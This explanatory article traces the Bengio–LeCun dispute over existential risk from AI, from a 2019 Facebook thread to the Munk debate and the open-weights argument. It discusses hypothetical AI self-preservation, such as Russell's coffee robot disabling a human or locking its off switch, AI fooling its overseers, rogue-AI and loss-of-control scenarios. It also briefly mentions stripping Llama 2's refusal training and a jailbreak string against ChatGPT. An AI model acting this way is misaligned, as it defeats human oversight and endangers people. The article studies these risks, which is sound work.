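# Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun: their public disagreement over existential risk from AI

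## How Bengio and LeCun came to disagree, 2019 to spring 2023

Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on data. Nearly all of today's AI uses deep learning, and journalists often call the three the "godfathers" of the field, as CBS News (2026) did in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. Bengio and LeCun disagree about whether AI could end humanity or permanently disempower it. Their disagreement was mild when it surfaced on Facebook in 2019, but by June 2023 they were arguing opposite sides in a staged debate.

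In the spring of 2023 Bengio was a professor at the Université de Montréal. He was also founder and scientific director of Mila, the Quebec AI institute (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, 2023). He is still a professor and advises Mila, but he now also runs research at LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit. LawZero's *Yoshua Bengio* traces the nonprofit's founding in 2025 to his decision in 2023 to spend the rest of his career on reducing catastrophic AI risks. His proposed AI design, Scientist AI, would estimate what is true and have no goals of its own. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

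LeCun joined New York University in 2003 and Facebook, now Meta, in 2013. In 2023 he was Meta's chief AI scientist and a professor at the university. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, and is its executive chairman, according to the World Economic Forum's *Yann LeCun*. The company wants to build "world models", which Fortune (2025) described as systems that understand physics, keep a lasting memory and plan, whereas chatbots only predict the next word. It raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round, Bloomberg reported in *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). LeCun's design, objective-driven AI, would plan actions towards a stated objective within built-in safety limits. As of October 2026, his view of the danger had not softened, according to Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about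 human extinction* (2026).

Some terms recur throughout the dispute. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing control of its future. Superhuman AI is AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that has learned to predict the next piece of text; most of today's AI assistants run on one. An agent is an AI system that chooses and takes actions to reach a goal, rather than only answering questions. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend, and a guardrail is a part of the system, or a check on it, that rules out harmful actions. A model has open weights if its developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. The 2019 quarrel was mostly about instrumental goals, which are goals that help in reaching almost any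 other goal, such as staying switched on.

### The Facebook thread of 2019

The disagreement began with *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019), an opinion article LeCun wrote with the neuroscientist Tony Zador for Scientific American. They argued that people overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence helped individuals gain social rank and so have offspring. But intelligence is only a means of reaching goals, and the goals of survival and reproduction came from natural selection, which built them into even the simplest organisms. AI systems never went through natural selection, so people can use the systems' intelligence for whatever purpose they choose. LeCun and Zador cited orangutans, which are intelligent and largely solitary, and female Asian elephants, which live in cooperative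 groups without clear hierarchies. Males of both species do fight over females, and LeCun and Zador concluded that dominance is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.

In the Scientific American article, they expected armies to weaponize AI and many workers to lose their jobs to it. They ranked both dangers above a robot takeover.

The animal evidence supports only the conclusion that high intelligence can exist without much appetite for rank. It has little bearing on a machine with a fixed goal, because elephants aren't maximising an objective that someone else specified. LeCun posted the article on Facebook at the end of September 2019, according to Parlons Futur's *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio*, and commenters raised this objection. One of them, Elliot Olds, wrote that an AI with the goal of making as much money as possible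 on the stock market would resist shutdown and seek power, because both would help it make money.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, put this in mathematical terms. The fullest transcript, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, gives his argument in a few lines. It uses a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent acts step by step, the results depend partly on chance, and the best plan is the one with the highest expected reward. The agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human in the model has some probability, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The best plan then includes pressing the button, because the agent can't fetch coffee once it is switched off, even though nobody has programmed it with hatred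 or a survival instinct.

Bengio asked LeCun to respond, and LeCun gave five arguments. Once the robot has brought the coffee, he wrote, it has no more reason to preserve itself and its owner can turn it off. One would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguard terms, and "rather incompetent" to leave out a way of adding terms later, when unforeseen bad behaviour appeared. If all that failed, he argued, the machine could still be physically attacked, because a powerful machine is big and needs a lot of energy. The attacker would not need to be intelligent, just as a virus can kill a person. Finally, people could build a second machine to neutralise the first. He said the second machine would win every time if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones.

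Some of these replies are stronger than others. A robot that has finished its task has nothing left to protect, but Olds's stock trader never finishes its task. The virus shows that a simple thing can sometimes defeat a clever one, but LeCun needed this to be true nearly always. LeCun's case depends mainly on the safeguard terms.

### The coffee robot in numbers

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from the thread. Suppose that delivering the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, failing to deliver it is worth 0, and there is a 1% chance that the human switches the robot off first. If the robot simply goes for the coffee, it can expect 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99. If it disables the human first, it is sure to deliver and can expect 1. So it disables the human for a gain of 0.01.

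A safeguard of the kind LeCun proposed, such as a penalty of 10 for harming the human, would lower the value of disabling the human to 1 − 10 = −9, and the robot would stop doing it. But the robot might also be able to lock the door to the room with the off switch, which nobody thought to penalise.

| What the robot does | Value with no safeguard | Value with a penalty of 10 for harming the human |
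|---|---|---|
| Goes for the coffee and leaves the human and the switch alone | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Disables the human, then goes for the coffee | 1 | −9 |
| Locks the door to the switch, then goes for the coffee | 1 | 1 |

This supports LeCun fairly well, because the pull towards self-preservation is worth exactly 0.01 and any penalty above that cancels it. It also fits his later remark in the thread that instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives than hardwired objectives. Zador has a point as well. He doubted that attacking humans would be the best plan for a robot short of omnipotence, because humans would retaliate. If the attack had even a 2% chance of ending in the robot's destruction, it would be worth 0.98, and the robot would do better to risk being switched off. Russell's result holds only if the robot loses almost nothing by interfering, but it loses less as it becomes more capable.

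Russell's point still holds in the last row. A penalty covers the actions its author thought of, but leaves the robot with a reason to avoid shutdown in other ways. Zador gave an example when he said that an omnipotent robot could protect itself just as well by putting a forcefield around its off switch. He meant this as a reason not to expect killing, but Russell answered that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things we are trying to avoid. People can penalise locked doors too, and LeCun's mechanism for adding terms exists for this purpose. It works if people notice the omission in time and the robot has not already made itself impossible to correct.

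The example cannot show how hard it is to write an objective with nothing important missing, and the thread did not settle the question. LeCun agreed that designing good objectives is hard, but thought it would be much easier for machines than for people, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly, while a person's can be shaped only through education and law. Responding to a similar argument, Richard Mallah, another participant, said that there are too many caveats to add one by one, and that commercial pressure pushes companies to sell AI before they have it right.

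The nearest thing to evidence was Facebook. LeCun said the company had stopped maximising clickthroughs several years earlier and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. He saw this as a routine case of people correcting bad side effects once they emerge. Russell thought it proved his point, because a company had put the wrong objective into a system that reaches billions of people. Both readings are fair, since Facebook did make the correction, but only after the damage had occurred.

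LeCun also claimed that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell offered climate change as a counterexample, since nobody designed it. LeCun did not respond to the example directly, but he said he thought the disagreement was over the risk of inadvertently building a system with enough power to threaten humanity and a bad objective that nobody can modify.

### Bengio as mediator

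Bengio spent most of the thread summarising each camp's arguments for the other. He concluded that the disagreement depended on whether people can handle misaligned values. He wrote that it was "not clear we can for sure", though it seemed reasonable to think that people would be able to in the future. He suggested that LeCun and Zador were perhaps satisfied with a 99.9% probability of success, and that Russell was not. The figure was a guess, but it is useful because it shows how the two sides could agree on every technical point and still disagree about whether to worry.

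He then asked how, even if there are ways to prevent rogue AI, anyone could guarantee that no one would release a dangerous system out of stupidity or greed for power. He added that the system need not even be superintelligent. Safeguard terms would not stop such a person, because they depend on the builder wanting safeguards, but LeCun's defensive machines might.

The two men also had a short technical exchange that addressed their disagreement more directly than the coffee example did. Bengio suggested that AI systems might one day surpass humans in ways that foil our attempts to set their objectives. LeCun replied that we could then build equally powerful AI systems to set the objectives, like the discriminator in a generative adversarial network. In such a network, which Bengio had helped to invent, one part generates images, for example, and the other, the discriminator, learns to tell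 them from real ones. Bengio pointed out that such learned judges tend to be biased, and that a generator trained against a fixed discriminator ends up producing a single type of output. This is the same problem as in the locked door example, except that the blind spot is now in the system that sets the objectives.

Still, Bengio's position in 2019 was closer to LeCun's than to alarm. He agreed that we have much more control over machines than over humans, and said that he and LeCun both saw the problem as quite different from the Terminator scenarios in the media. He thought machines of the worrying kind were "not for tomorrow". LeCun went further, writing that no AI system of the day was really autonomous and that until somebody had "a hint of a beginning of a design" for one, they were arguing about the sex of angels. Bengio thought it was not too early to start.

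### What changed Bengio's mind

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on an LLM, in November 2022. Bengio had what TIME called a "visceral" reaction, and needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. His own account, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), describes a more gradual change. At first he looked for ChatGPT's failures and found them. Within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it handled language and how it could produce at least the appearance of reasoning. Its successor, GPT-4, came out in March 2023 and reasoned visibly better. Yet Bengio suspected that the design was fundamentally the same, with only more computing power and more or better training.

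Bengio was unsettled by how far scale alone had taken AI, because he had assumed that deliberate reasoning would need new ingredients and had been working on some of them for over two years. If his own research might supply the rest, he reasoned, human-level AI could not be as distant as he had thought. He had estimated that it was decades to centuries away, and now put it at 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. He also accepted Hinton's argument that human-level systems would soon become superhuman, because computers can pass on what they have learned many orders of magnitude faster than people can by talking.

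In March he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, that asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Fortune (2023) listed him as the first signatory. In his explanation, *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he wrote that he would probably not have signed a year earlier. He called it technically wrong to think that GPT-4 would become autonomous, and thought the likely danger was what malicious or careless people would do with such tools in the coming years. He had treated this danger as a separate worry in 2019, and now he put it first.

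Loss of control became a more prominent concern for Bengio in May, when he published *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He argued step by step. Brains are biological machines, so a machine can in principle have human-level intelligence. A computer that learned as well as a human would overtake humans, because it could read far faster and its copies could pool their experience. Engineers already know how to train systems to pursue goals, so a superintelligent AI with goals is possible. If those goals do not strictly include the well-being of humanity, the AI could do catastrophic harm. Bengio gave the example of an AI told to fix climate change that designs a virus to decimate the human population because humans are the main obstacle.

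Bengio concluded that somebody *could* build a rogue AI, but conceded that this does not mean anybody will. LeCun could accept every step of the argument and still say, as he had in 2019, that nobody would be so stupid. Bengio answered by describing several ways it might happen. A single person bent on genocide would be enough, once the method was public and the hardware cheap. Competing companies and armies might give their systems more autonomy because autonomous systems perform better, and instrumental goals would then lead those systems to go rogue. He also no longer thought autonomous machines were far off, since Auto-GPT, a program that turns an LLM into an agent, already existed. He did agree with LeCun that nobody should design survival instincts into AI.

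At the end of May Bengio signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. It came from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit. The press presented his signing as remorse, and The Batch, in *Bengio, Too, is Anxious About AI* (2023), repeated a BBC report that he felt "lost". Bengio later denied saying that.

LeCun was unmoved, and at a press event in Paris in June he called the idea that AI gravely threatens humanity "preposterously ridiculous", as Taylor (2023) reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. He said there was "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, but thought this was many years away. The machines would still run in a data centre that people could switch off, he argued, and if a design looked unsafe, "you just don't build it". He compared asking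 how to make human-level AI safe to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one.

The turbojet comparison made the same argument as the one about the sex of angels, and it is reasonable if one believes that the AI in question has not yet been designed. Bengio had believed much the same until that winter. But the comparison has a weakness that LeCun himself had exposed in 2019, when he recalled that early jetliners lost their wings. Engineers made aircraft safe by learning from crashes, which is possible only when people survive to learn from them. Not building unsafe AI would also require every builder to recognise the danger and stop.

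Bengio has since judged his earlier self more harshly. In October 2026 he published an open letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, in the newsletter Transformer. He wrote that he had long played down his colleagues' warnings through motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe" so he could keep doing the work he loved. He had told himself that catastrophic risks, if real, were remote, and that others would find fixes in time.

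The Facebook thread only partly supports this. Bengio put the danger far in the future there, but he did not brush it aside. He asked for more research on it and brought up misuse unprompted. His admission of motivated reasoning explains why he held his earlier belief but does not show that the belief was false, so it does not count against LeCun, who may have other reasons for holding it. In 2023 Bengio acknowledged that biases were probably still affecting his thinking, and he asked people on both sides to look for theirs. He had already read and understood Russell's case for worry in 2019, in a draft of the book *Human Compatible*, and what changed later was his estimate of how much time was left.

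## The Munk Debate of June 2023

Bengio and LeCun debated each other on 22 June 2023 at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. The Munk Debates, a Canadian series, set the resolution: "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat." The event sold out, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. Bengio argued for the resolution with Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who had led the call for a pause in AI training. LeCun argued against it with Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute.

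Each speaker had six minutes to open and a short rebuttal, followed by about 40 minutes of open discussion and then closing statements (Karl von Wendt, 2023, *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*). The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, had interviewed all four speakers beforehand for The Hub, a Canadian news site. Bengio and LeCun explained their reasoning at more length in those interviews than a six-minute speech allows.

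### Bengio's case

Bengio began with a claim he had defended in May, that machines smarter than people are possible, and added that they might be close. He said GPT-4 was not dangerous by itself and still lacked deliberate reasoning, which he called System 2. He didn't claim to know whether researchers would find the missing ingredients in a few years or in decades. His *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* takes the same position and calls the longer wait the lucky case.

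He then told Griffiths that once many people can get hold of such machines, it is "almost certain" that some of them, out of malice or a poor understanding of AI, will give instructions that could lead to a major catastrophe.

The other danger, loss of control, requires no bad intentions. As with Russell's coffee robot, a system with almost any goal has a reason to survive until it reaches that goal. Bengio argued that it also has a reason to control its surroundings, which may include pleasing or fooling the people who gave it the goal. He added that people find it very hard to tell a machine exactly what they intend, so the goal is likely to be slightly wrong.

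Bengio concluded that the world should prepare. He said the missing ingredients for superhuman AI might be far off, but asked, "can we take a chance?" He would worry even if it were 20 years away, because societies react slowly, and he pointed to the decades in which governments had done little about climate change.

This is a good argument for the research and regulation Bengio was asking for, but it supports the resolution less well. Somebody will probably try to misuse a powerful AI, but whether they succeed depends on the defences, and Bengio said little about those. A major catastrophe also need not be existential. Loss of control could be, by definition, but Bengio was less certain about it and spoke of "lots of scenarios that we don't fully understand".

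### LeCun's case

LeCun told Griffiths that AI safety was "just another engineering problem" and repeated the comparison with the turbojets of 1930 that he had made in Paris. He said that engineers later put enormous resources into making jet engines safe, and that people now fly without worrying about them.

He also rejected the idea of a sudden takeover. He said that people would have to build human-level AI explicitly and that it would not simply emerge. They would begin with systems much less intelligent than humans, run them in a closed test environment where they could turn them off, and gradually make them smarter. The progression he described starts at the level of a mouse, according to *Munk Debate on AI*, a 2025 commentary that defends his approach as a reasonable way to do safety research. Repeating his argument from 2019, he said the machines would not want to dominate anyone.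 If people found that they could not make such a system safe, he said, "we're just not going to build it".

He cited two precedents, nuclear-powered cars and Project Orion, an American plan for a nuclear-powered rocket. He said both looked promising in the 1950s, but people stopped work on them because they were too dangerous.

The step-by-step plan works if each stage reveals the faults of the next. That is plausible for many faults, but builders can learn little about what a stronger system would do from one too weak to interfere with its off switch. According to *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, Video Highlight's automatic summary of the recording, Tegmark objected on stage that gradual refinement may work for weaker technologies but not for superhuman AI.

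The nuclear examples are also selective. Carmakers lost little by giving up nuclear cars because petrol worked well enough. Governments kept building nuclear weapons, which were far more dangerous, because their rivals had them. Whether people would stop building an unsafe AI depends on what they think they would lose to a competitor by stopping.

Griffiths asked LeCun about people who want to do harm. LeCun called this a legitimate concern, but one as old as technology. He expected well-meaning people to have the stronger AI, because they far outnumber the bad actors and have more money. As evidence, he cited social media companies, which use AI to find and remove terrorist propaganda and hate speech.

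This is real evidence, but it comes from a case that favors the defender. A social media company controls its own platform, can scan every post and can survive missing some of them. Someone defending a population against an engineered virus has none of these advantages. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Munk AI debate*, raised the more basic objection that good people can have the stronger AI only if somebody knows how to make a powerful AI do what they want, so LeCun's answer on misuse depends on his answer on loss of control.

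LeCun believed objective-driven AI was that answer. But he told Griffiths that nobody had built it yet, "so we don't know if it works."

### Tegmark and Mitchell

Tegmark described three ways AI could wipe people out. A system might relentlessly pursue a goal that conflicts with ours, much as people have driven species extinct by clearing forests for money. Somebody might tell an obedient system to kill as many people as possible. Or people might hand over control gradually, because companies, armies and governments that let AI decide would beat those that did not. Tim Scarfe and David Foster, discussing the debate on the podcast MLST, found this too speculative and said Tegmark had given no credible mechanism for extinction.

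Mitchell regarded the danger as speculation. She told Griffiths that people learn much of what they know about the world by acting in it, whereas LLMs learn only from language. She saw AI systems as tools with no desires. She found only misuse plausible as a route to disaster, and she expected society's institutions and technologies to cope with it. On stage she also called it a fallacy that a machine smarter than people could misunderstand an order to fix climate change, the example Bengio had used in May. Byrnes replied that a machine, like an intelligent sociopath, could understand perfectly well what people want and have no motivation to do it.

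LeCun and Mitchell were on the same side but disagreed about whether human-level AI was near. Byrnes summed up the four positions roughly as follows.

| Speaker | When human-level or superhuman AI might arrive | Part played by LLMs | Is there a threat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and Tegmark | Perhaps in 5 to 20 years | A large part of the reason to expect it | Yes |
| LeCun | Perhaps in 5 to 20 years | None, because another design will get there | No, because people will make it safe |
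| Mitchell | Not in the foreseeable future | None, because they are fundamentally limited | No, because nothing that powerful is coming |

If LeCun's research succeeded, Mitchell would lose her main reason for not worrying. LeCun was closer to Bengio on timing than to Mitchell, his debate partner. Mitchell's position also requires great confidence about the future. Byrnes agreed with her that LLMs were a dead end, but pointed out that many researchers work on other approaches, and thought nobody could be 99% sure that the whole field was more than 30 years from success.

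### Whether a solvable problem is a threat

LeCun denied that there was a threat but also proposed a way to avert it. Bengio argued during the debate that if LeCun was proposing ways to make AI safe, then "there is a problem that needs to be fixed".

Byrnes compared the risk from AI to the risk of fire in a city. Fires rarely spread from street to street because fire departments and fire codes prevent it. An outside observer can fairly say that the danger is small, but the fire chief has to think about it constantly. LeCun judged the risk as an outside observer would, although his role as Meta's chief AI scientist was closer to the fire chief's. He told Griffiths that he had thought a lot about safety: "I have a solution. So I'm not worried."

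The two men were in effect estimating the risk under different assumptions about safety work. If, for illustration, the chance of catastrophe were 20% with no safety work and 0.1% with all the work needed, Bengio would be right that AI poses a serious threat, and LeCun would be right that it will probably turn out fine if people do the work.

Bengio and LeCun disagreed about whether ordinary incentives would make AI safe. LeCun thought they would: "If they're dangerous, people will not want them." Aircraft became safe this way, since passengers avoid airlines that crash. These incentives work less well when the harm falls on everyone, including people who never bought the product. Krueger, an AI researcher who commented on von Wendt's post, called safety from existential risk a common good, which companies can be expected to undersupply. A company that delays a product to make it safer bears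 the whole cost of the delay, while the entire world benefits from avoiding a catastrophe. Bengio made a related point on stage about fossil fuel companies, whose profits had diverged from the public interest, and argued that governments should step in.

Bengio makes the stronger argument in this exchange. LeCun's optimism may be justified, but it depends on AI developers taking the danger seriously, and they have less reason to do so if a leading scientist tells them there is no threat.

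Byrnes did not think this was the main source of confusion, and he listed four others. The speakers kept discussing whether LLMs would lead to dangerous AI and how soon, though the resolution mentioned no technology or date. He wrote that if astronomers saw a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat. He faulted Bengio for nearly conceding that the danger had to be less than 20 years away to matter. Bengio had said the opposite to Griffiths, so he probably just presented his view badly. All four speakers and Griffiths also moved from whether the risk exists to what governments should do about it. Mitchell argued that talk of extinction distracts from misinformation and bias, but this argument assumes that the risk is tiny and so cannot help to show that it is. Finally, both sides used arguments partly for the mood they created.

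The size of the risk did bear on the resolution, but the debaters gave few numbers. Tegmark said that he and Bengio were only arguing that the risk was "not zero percent", and LeCun called it "negligible". According to von Wendt, LeCun compared it to the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million, and Mitchell refused to give a figure. Taken literally, LeCun's comparison is justified only if he is nearly certain that AI won't wipe out humanity, and someone who is 99% sure that every builder will be careful still has to account for the other 1%.

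Von Wendt at first wrote that Bengio put the probability of existential catastrophe at 10 to 50%. A comment under the account name Yoshua Bengio corrected this, saying that "my 10 to 50% estimate" was for superhuman AI. The estimate came from a show of hands among reinforcement learning researchers at a workshop, most of whom had little or no exposure to AI safety. Von Wendt accepted the correction. The figure therefore does not directly measure how likely Bengio thought a catastrophe was.

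### The vote

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the resolution and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they were open to changing their minds. The voting system failed, so the organisers collected the final votes by email. An early figure of 61% to 39% circulated, and von Wendt's post repeated it, but the organisers' tally was 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a 3-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell. The side that gains votes wins, even if most voters still disagree with it, as almost two-thirds did here.

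The result proves very little. Von Wendt noted that nobody knew how many people had replied. If 500 people had replied, and they were a random sample of the audience, the standard error would be √(0.64 × 0.36 ÷ 500), or about 2 percentage points. A gap of 3 points or more would then appear about one time in six even if the audience's opinion had not changed.

The people who answered the email were probably not a random sample either. If 20% of the resolution's supporters and 23% of its opponents replied, the result would be the reported 64% to 36% even if nobody had changed their mind.

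Even a real swing would not show that LeCun and Mitchell argued better, because Bengio and Tegmark started with twice as many supporters to lose. If one person in ten on each side had switched, support would have fallen from 67% to 63.6%. For the same reason, the notice from Munk Debates (2023) is wrong to say that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions. The swing is the difference between the numbers who moved in each direction, so many more may have changed their minds.

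A little evidence suggests a larger shift. Von Wendt counted the raised hands in the video among people sitting behind the stage and found almost a tie. But they were a small part of the audience, and he had no count of their views at the start.

### LeCun's five-year forecast

In his interview with Griffiths, LeCun called chatbots such as ChatGPT "intrinsically unsafe". They are autoregressive LLMs, which produce text one piece at a time, each piece depending on the ones before. He did not believe that making them bigger would lead to human-level intelligence, but said that if it did, the resulting systems would be unsafe too. "My bet is that within five years, those autoregressive LLMs will disappear," he said. He predicted that more controllable systems, able to reason and plan, would replace them.

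The five years end in June 2028. With about 18 months left, the forecast looks likely to fail, and LeCun's own complaints are good evidence of this. In July 2026 he said that everyone in Silicon Valley was working on the same language-model recipe and no one dared depart from it, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026). At that year's VivaTech conference he called LLMs useful, and even superhuman at translation and some coding, as French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reported.

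Today's models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, a method called chain-of-thought. A defender of LeCun's forecast might say that the LLMs of 2023 have gone because their successors can reason, but LeCun does not count this as the replacement he had in mind. In an interview with Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, he called the method "a very, very inefficient way of coercing autoregressive prediction systems" to approach reasoning. Both he and Bengio had said in 2023 that reasoning was missing. LeCun expected it to arrive with a new design, but developers got a good deal of it from the existing one.

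LeCun's later forecasts are looser. At Davos in January 2025, he expected a new paradigm for AI architectures to emerge within three to five years, according to the World Economic Forum. That moves the end of the window to 2030, and a new design could emerge without LLMs disappearing. In 2026 he has mostly argued that LLMs have a ceiling. At Brown University (2026), he called the industry's bet that they will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". In Seoul in October, he said that LLMs do well at coding and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but that the next breakthrough will come from systems that understand the physical world, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026).

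He supports this with a calculation, which he repeated in an interview covered by IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, at about three bytes each. That comes to 60 to 90 terabytes, which he rounds up to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second to the brain, for a total of about 115 terabytes. So a small child has taken in as much data through the eyes alone as the largest models get from nearly all the public text on the internet. LeCun concludes that AI will never reach human level by training on text alone.

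The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't fully support the conclusion. Raw bytes are a poor measure of what a learner can use, because most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before. People who are blind from birth also grow up with ordinary human intelligence. LeCun's stronger evidence is that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, while no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (Cadot, 2026) reports that he and Randall Balestriero published a study in October 2026 in which a small model with well-chosen data formed a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size. The study gives LeCun some experimental support, since it is evidence that size isn't all that matters, but it doesn't show that LLMs are about to stop improving.

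Part of LeCun's reassurance rested on the forecast. He agreed in 2023 that LLMs were unsafe, but he was not worried because he expected developers to abandon them before they became powerful enough to be dangerous. Developers have instead made them far more capable. LeCun may still be right that LLMs will never reach human level, but if he is wrong, his 2023 argument implies that the resulting AI would be unsafe.

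## The argument over open weights, from October 2023

LeCun considered LLMs unsafe by design but too limited to be very dangerous, and he wanted developers to publish their weights. In July 2023, Meta published the weights of its Llama 2 model but, as Fast Company Middle East noted, not the training data. That October, LeCun and Bengio argued on Facebook about whether companies should keep publishing weights as models became more powerful. Both said "open source", though "open weights" would have been more accurate.

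### The Facebook exchange

LeCun started the exchange with a post saying that the "silent majority" of AI scientists and engineers needed to speak up. He addressed those who did not believe in extinction scenarios, or who believed that people could make AI powerful and safe, and who thought open source platforms were the best way to do it. The post drew more than 150 comments, according to VentureBeat.

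Bengio answered LeCun point by point. He wrote that the risk of extinction called for prudence, because nobody had given him a credible argument that people would be safe with powerful unaligned AI. He agreed that people have agency, but estimated that the world was investing 50 to 100 times more in AI capabilities than in safety and governance. He said he had supported open source all his adult life, but future AI systems would be more powerful, and the wrong people could do more harm with them. Releasing them openly would be "like giving dangerous weapons to everyone", he wrote. He compared LeCun's position to the libertarian view that anyone may own a machine gun, a view he remembered LeCun rejecting. He added that governments do not let just anyone build nuclear bombs, handle dangerous pathogens or fly passenger jets.

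LeCun rejected the comparison with weapons, saying that people design AI to enhance human intelligence, not to cause harm. He also said a lot of money was already going into AI safety. Jason Eisner, a Johns Hopkins professor and research director at Microsoft Semantic Machines, sided with Bengio on the comparison. Bengio replied that nobody could reduce the risk to zero, but that restricting access to powerful systems would limit the harm.

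LeCun's objection holds for machine guns but not for jets or pathogens. Engineers design jets to carry passengers, and biologists keep pathogens partly to develop vaccines, but governments restrict access to both because a careless or malicious person could do harm with them. Bengio's comparison is weak because calling AI a weapon assumes that attackers gain more from it than defenders do, and an AI that finds holes in software for an attacker can also find them for someone who wants to fix them.

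### "You and Yoshua"

Two weeks later, just before the first international AI safety summit, LeCun continued the argument on X. In a reply to Tegmark, reproduced in the forum thread *Regulate Us!*, he accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting regulatory capture, which means bending an industry's rules to suit its established companies. He wrote that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to those who wanted to ban open research. He then told Hinton, "You and Yoshua are inadvertently helping" people who wanted to protect their business by banning open models, according to Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023).

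Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, said that big technology companies were lying about some risks to shut down competition. LeCun replied that some of the companies' leaders were "genuinely worried", VentureBeat reported. He thought they had a superiority complex, which led them to believe that they, but not the public, could be trusted with powerful AI.

Bengio told Business Insider that LeCun could not know that AI was safe, because nobody knew. But he also wanted governments to listen to independent voices as well as companies, and he called concentration of power "the number two problem", after existential risk. That autumn, both men said AI was keeping them up at night, Bengio because he worried about his grandson's generation and LeCun because he worried that a handful of American and Chinese companies would control everyone's AI. LeCun also posted a photo of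 himself with Hinton and Bengio as a reminder that people can disagree about important things and stay friends.

LeCun's charge is about the effect of the warnings, so Bengio's sincerity doesn't rebut it. But the charge doesn't show that the warnings are false, since a danger can be real even if somebody profits from regulating it. Companies also stood to gain from openness. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* suggested that Meta might want its models to become a kind of operating system for AI applications, as Android is for phones, and earn money from services built on top. LeCun has kept his position since leaving Meta, which suggests that he wasn't just speaking for his employer.

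### Bengio's case for restricting releases

Bengio made his fullest case in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), for a US Senate forum that December. He first argued that developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can undo this by training it further. People had removed Llama 2's safeguards with little effort and a few hundred dollars.

A developer also can't recall a model's weights after releasing them. Copies end up on countless machines, and nobody can tell a government where they are or how people use them. The company behind a closed model, by contrast, can block an abusive user or withdraw the model.

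Finally, Bengio argued that one user might be enough to cause grave harm. An AI that could design a deadly virus that spreads easily would be a grave danger even if it were bad at everything else. Open weights would also make it cheaper to build an uncontrollable AI, perhaps by accident, because the builder could start from a finished model. He concluded that a regulator, rather than a company's chief executive, should decide whether to release a powerful model.

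The point about recall is the strongest of these. Bengio noted that safeguards on closed models fail too, citing researchers who had found a string of characters that made ChatGPT answer any question. But OpenAI can respond by changing ChatGPT for everyone, while Meta can't change the copies of Llama 2 that people have already downloaded.

### LeCun's case for openness

LeCun expects people to get most of their information through AI assistants. Whoever controls the assistants will then have great influence over what people read and believe. If the assistants all come from a few companies, he argued on X, democracy and cultural diversity will suffer. With open models, people everywhere could contribute to the platforms, much as they do to Wikipedia.

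In *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), written for the Senate Intelligence Committee that September, LeCun also argued that openness makes AI safer because more people can test an open model, find its vulnerabilities and fix them in public. He pointed to Linux and other open source programs, which run the internet's infrastructure.

The comparison with Linux is only partly right. Programmers can read source code and fix the faulty line, and nearly everyone who runs the program wants the fix. A model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read this way. Researchers can still learn a great deal from them and publish a safer version, but an attacker will keep the old one.

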